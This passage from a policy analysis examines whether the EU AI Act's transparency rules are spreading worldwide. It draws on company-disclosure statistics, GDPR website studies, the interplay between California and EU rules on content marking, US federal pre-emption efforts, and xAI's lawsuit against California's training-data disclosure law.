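About 96 companies, or 3 per cent of the sample, are therefore non-EU companies that cite the Act. (The report also gives 28.7 per cent for the share with a framework, but this looks like an error, since it adds that nearly nine in ten companies have none.)

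EU companies in the sample are about four times as likely to cite the law as companies elsewhere. The sample includes 676 European companies outside the UK, some of them Swiss or Norwegian, so the 109 EU companies that cite the law make up at least 16 per cent of the EU total. The 96 citing companies based elsewhere make up at most about 4 per cent of the non-EU companies.

Many of the 96 non-EU companies probably have to follow the Act. Hajdari first says they have no legal obligation to do so, but later explains that the Act covers foreign companies whose systems people use in the EU, a point the Thomson Reuters Foundation also makes. About 34 of the 96 (35 per cent) are American, and more than half of those are in information technology. Large American technology companies usually have European customers, so the Act probably binds most of them for at least some products.

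In *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an outside contributor to The Brussels Times reads the same figures more hopefully. The contributor argues that market access, legal reach and fines of up to 7 per cent of turnover make it safer for a global company to use the Act as its benchmark everywhere than to run separate systems. That may be true of internal governance, such as a list of AI systems in use or a procedure for testing them. But the 7 per cent maximum applies to banned uses of AI, and the limit for breaches of Article 50 is 3 per cent. The contributor also accepts that some American companies responded to earlier EU laws by changing only their European services.

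The comparison with voluntary frameworks is a stronger point in the Act's favour. Only 12 per cent of companies with a framework cite the one published by NIST, the American standards agency, and 10 per cent cite the international ISO standards. The Thomson Reuters Foundation infers that companies respond more to binding law. That is plausible, although a company may also use a voluntary framework without citing it.

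None of these figures shows that a product changed. A company can cite the Act in its annual report and still show American users no label, notice or explanation. Large companies also publish more about their governance in general, so the number of citations partly reflects how much companies publish. Of the companies in the sample worth at least $50 billion, 60 per cent have an AI strategy, compared with 33 per cent of those worth under $2 billion.

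### European exporters

Kullas, Küsters and Spiegelhalter of the Centre for European Policy (cep), a think tank, surveyed 40 companies together with a German business association. Twenty-nine agreed at least partly that their products must meet EU requirements when sold outside the EU, and 24 said they often or always followed EU labelling rules there. But 28 saw the spread of product rules as a disadvantage overall, mainly because of higher production costs, while three saw it as an advantage.

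The companies were less likely to apply EU rules on AI and cybersecurity in their factories abroad. Thirteen did so always or frequently, and 19 rarely or never. These are the survey's only figures on AI, and they concern how companies make their products rather than what they tell customers.

With 40 companies, chance could move the figure for product rules by about 14 percentage points in either direction. The question also combined legal obligation with commercial choice, so the answers cannot distinguish companies that must follow foreign laws copied from EU rules from companies that simply prefer one design. European manufacturers can easily export the European version because they design for their home market first, whereas an American chatbot company starts with a version designed for the US.

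About 70 per cent of the companies surveyed gave the EU's influence on international standards significant credit for the spread of its rules, but only about half gave the same credit to the rules' strictness. Kullas and colleagues conclude that the Brussels effect is real but cannot justify strict regulation, since companies do not find it much of a competitive advantage. Supporters of transparency rules could reply that the rules exist to inform people rather than to help exporters, so they can be worth their cost even if most companies dislike them.

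### Websites after the GDPR

The GDPR has been in force long enough for researchers to measure what companies did outside Europe. Brookings says that many of the world's websites adopted European consent notices, and three studies broadly support this, with one important exception.

In *The Impact of User Location on Cookie Notices* (2019), van Eijk, Asghari, Winter and Narayanan visited 1,500 European, American and Canadian websites from locations in 18 countries. They found a cookie notice on 40 per cent of the sites. Whether a site showed one depended heavily on its domain, such as .de or .ca, but hardly at all on where the visitor was. Most sites seemed to apply one set of rules to everyone, but .com sites showed different notices to visitors inside and outside the EU.

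That exception matters for AI because the largest chatbots and image generators are international services, and many of them use .com addresses. A German newspaper gains little from a separate page for its few American readers, but an American company with millions of users on each side of the Atlantic has more reason to build two versions, and the staff to do it.

Peukert, Bechtold, Batikas and Kretschmer (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR took effect to six months after. Websites, including those the GDPR did not bind, sharply reduced their connections to outside technology providers such as advertising and analytics services. This is good evidence that websites changed what they did as well as what they told people. But the study covers only the first six months under the GDPR, and some sites may have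 changed because their suppliers did.

*The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (Linden, Khandelwal, Harkous and Fawaz, 2020) compared old and new versions of 6,278 English-language privacy policies. It found major revisions both inside and outside the EU, with larger changes to the text on European sites and mixed benefits for readers. This suggests that a duty to publish a notice spreads fairly easily, but that the notice may not help readers.

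The same method would work for AI. Researchers could open the same chatbots and image generators from Paris, Chicago and Nairobi and record every notice, label and mark. Ideally, they would have started before August 2026, but archived pages and files could supply some of the missing data.

### The 2022 forecast

In 2022, before ChatGPT was released, Brookings forecast how far each part of the AI Act would spread. It expected notices on chatbots to appear on most websites worldwide, because adding a sentence is easy and no company would build a separate chatbot to avoid it. Brookings thought apps designed for a single country might add the notice only in Europe, and it described the change as visible but minor.

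Large chatbot services did adopt notices in all countries telling users they are talking to an AI, as the forecast predicted, but it is hard to credit the EU with this. Character.AI and Anthropic had notices before Article 50 of the EU AI Act applied, California has required some commercial and political bots to identify themselves since 2019, and several governments now require much the same notice.

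The forecast suggested that disclosure could become widespread for both deepfakes and chatbots. Visible labels on images have not spread this way because they spoil the picture the customer wanted, and ByteDance's overseas service omits them by default.

Brookings expected a clear Brussels effect for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, reasoning that manufacturers prefer one production line. Nobody can test this until the EU's duties for those products start in 2028, but the reasoning seems weaker for software that a developer can divide into modules.

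The forecast varied most for high-risk services such as hiring and credit scoring. Under the forecast, a global platform such as LinkedIn would find it hard to separate out its European users and would change its system for everyone, while the developer of a local model would follow the Act only in Europe. Lending mostly fits the local case, since lenders use national credit files and write to applicants under national law. The duties for high-risk services have not started, so this distinction is still a prediction, though a convincing one.

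### California's influence on the EU

California and the EU have influenced each other's rules. California passed its AI Transparency Act in September 2024, before work began on the EU's code for marking AI content. The three chairs of the group that drafted the code's marking rules later said the Californian law played "an instrumental role" in defining and negotiating them. *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), a press release from the office of Senator Josh Becker, the law's author, includes their statement.

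The two documents describe similar checking tools and hidden marks, which supports the compliment, although Becker had an obvious interest in publishing it and the chairs had a reason to be polite. The influence was more on method than on scope, since only the EU's rules cover text.

California in turn adjusted its law to the EU's. According to National Law Review's *California's Ongoing AI Regulation* (2026), the state moved the start of its marking duties from 1 January to 2 August 2026 to match the AI Act. SB 1000 then brought the two laws closer in substance by dropping the visible-label option, which the EU does not require of generators.

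The EU undid part of this alignment by letting generators already on sale wait until 2 December to add hidden marks. For four months, an existing image generator had to mark its output for Californians but not for Europeans. If it marked everything during that time, Europeans received the marks because of California's law. This exchange fits Crum's account of regulators learning from each other better than it fits a theory in which one side sets the standard.

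### Delay in Europe

The EU's postponements weaken several of Bradford's conditions. A company has little reason to follow a duty worldwide before it takes effect in Europe, and foreign legislators have less reason to copy rules that the EU has delayed. Kullas and colleagues note that the EU often benefits from regulating first. It has now lost some of its lead on high-risk systems.

Political pressure may weaken confidence in the remaining dates. According to Crum, the Trump administration and American technology companies pushed back against EU digital rules, and European companies and politicians also asked for relief. The United States and the UK declined to sign the statement from the February 2025 Paris AI summit, although China signed it.

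The argument for delay is that the technical standards were late. Without them, each company would have had to guess what documentation was adequate, and foreign companies might have copied whichever guess was cheapest to follow. If the extra time produces good international standards, the rules could spread further than they would have in 2026. That depends on the standards arriving before the new dates and the EU not postponing again. The delay also affected documentation more than transparency to the public, since most of Article 50 started on time.

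### Federal moves against state laws

California's influence depends on whether the federal government lets states regulate AI. Under the US Constitution, Congress can override state law, a power called pre-emption. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year freeze on state AI rules, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze.

In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list burdensome ones. The list was to include laws that might violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech by forcing developers to disclose information. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

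The administration argues that 50 sets of rules burden companies, especially start-ups, and that a few states should not set policy for the whole country. The second complaint is strongest when there is a domestic version of the Brussels effect. If a company builds one American product to meet California's rules, Texans get a product shaped by rules they had no say in. Supporters of state laws reply that Congress has not passed a general AI law, so overriding the states would leave many users with no protection. Forty state attorneys general from both parties made that argument against the freeze.

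Trump's executive order could not repeal state laws by itself, and it did not stop states from legislating. California and New York both adopted new chatbot laws in autumn 2026. Trump asked his advisers to exclude child-safety laws from the federal override they were to propose, so rules on minors' chatbots are probably less likely to be overridden than those on training data or hidden marks.

If federal pre-emption of state rules succeeded, it could increase the EU's influence. American companies would no longer have to mark generated images under Californian law, but they would still have to under EU law. Whether they kept marking images for American users would show how much of their current marking is a response to EU rules.

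### The xAI case

The most direct legal threat to state transparency rules comes from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish a summary of the data used to train their generative AI systems released since January 2022. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the data sets, their size, whether they contain personal information or protected works, and when the developer collected them.

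xAI sued on 29 December 2025. Its complaint called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. The company argues that the state is compelling it to speak, and that a court should therefore uphold the law only if it serves a compelling interest and is tightly fitted to it. Lawyers call this test strict scrutiny, and few laws survive it. xAI also considers the law too vague, and argues that even a partial list of sources would tell rivals which data to collect.

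California treats the summaries as factual statements about a product, like the information on a food label, for which courts apply an easier test. The state argues that the summaries help people compare systems and see where biases might come from. It also argues that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. The Knight Institute, a free-speech institute at Columbia University, also supports the easier test. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that accurate information about commercial products helps people make informed choices, which is one purpose of free speech.

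Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March to block the law while the case continues. On the early evidence, he thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, applied a moderately strict test, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, so the duty still applies.

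Each side has a serious weakness. In 2024 the same appeal court sided with Musk's social network X against another Californian disclosure law, which required platforms to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. That precedent helps xAI, but a list of data sources involves far less opinion than a definition of hate speech. xAI also argues that the law's exemptions for security and defence make it discriminate between kinds of speech, but LawAI, a legal research institute, finds this argument weak. California's weakness is that the 12 topics are open-ended, and one of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked its lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

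The summaries that companies have published so far reveal little. OpenAI's describes the data for all its systems together, listing only broad sources such as public material, partnerships and users. xAI's is similarly broad. An illustrator can learn that a company collected pictures from the public web, but not whether it used hers. This undermines both xAI's claim that the law destroys its secrets and California's claim that the summaries tell people much.

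The effect on other laws depends on the court's reasoning. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad free-speech ruling could affect measures such as SB 53, California's safety-disclosure law for the most advanced models. It could also affect chatbot notices and hidden marks, since these too are statements that a state orders a company to make. A notice such as "You are talking to an AI" would probably pass the easier test because it is short, factual and reveals no secret, but under strict scrutiny the state would have to defend every such notice. A ruling confined to trade secrets would not affect notices or marks.

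Even if xAI won in California, the EU's AI Act would still require providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The US Constitution does not limit what the EU can ask of companies that sell there. A company can show a chatbot notice or a visible label only to users in one region, but anyone in California can read the summary it publishes for Europeans.
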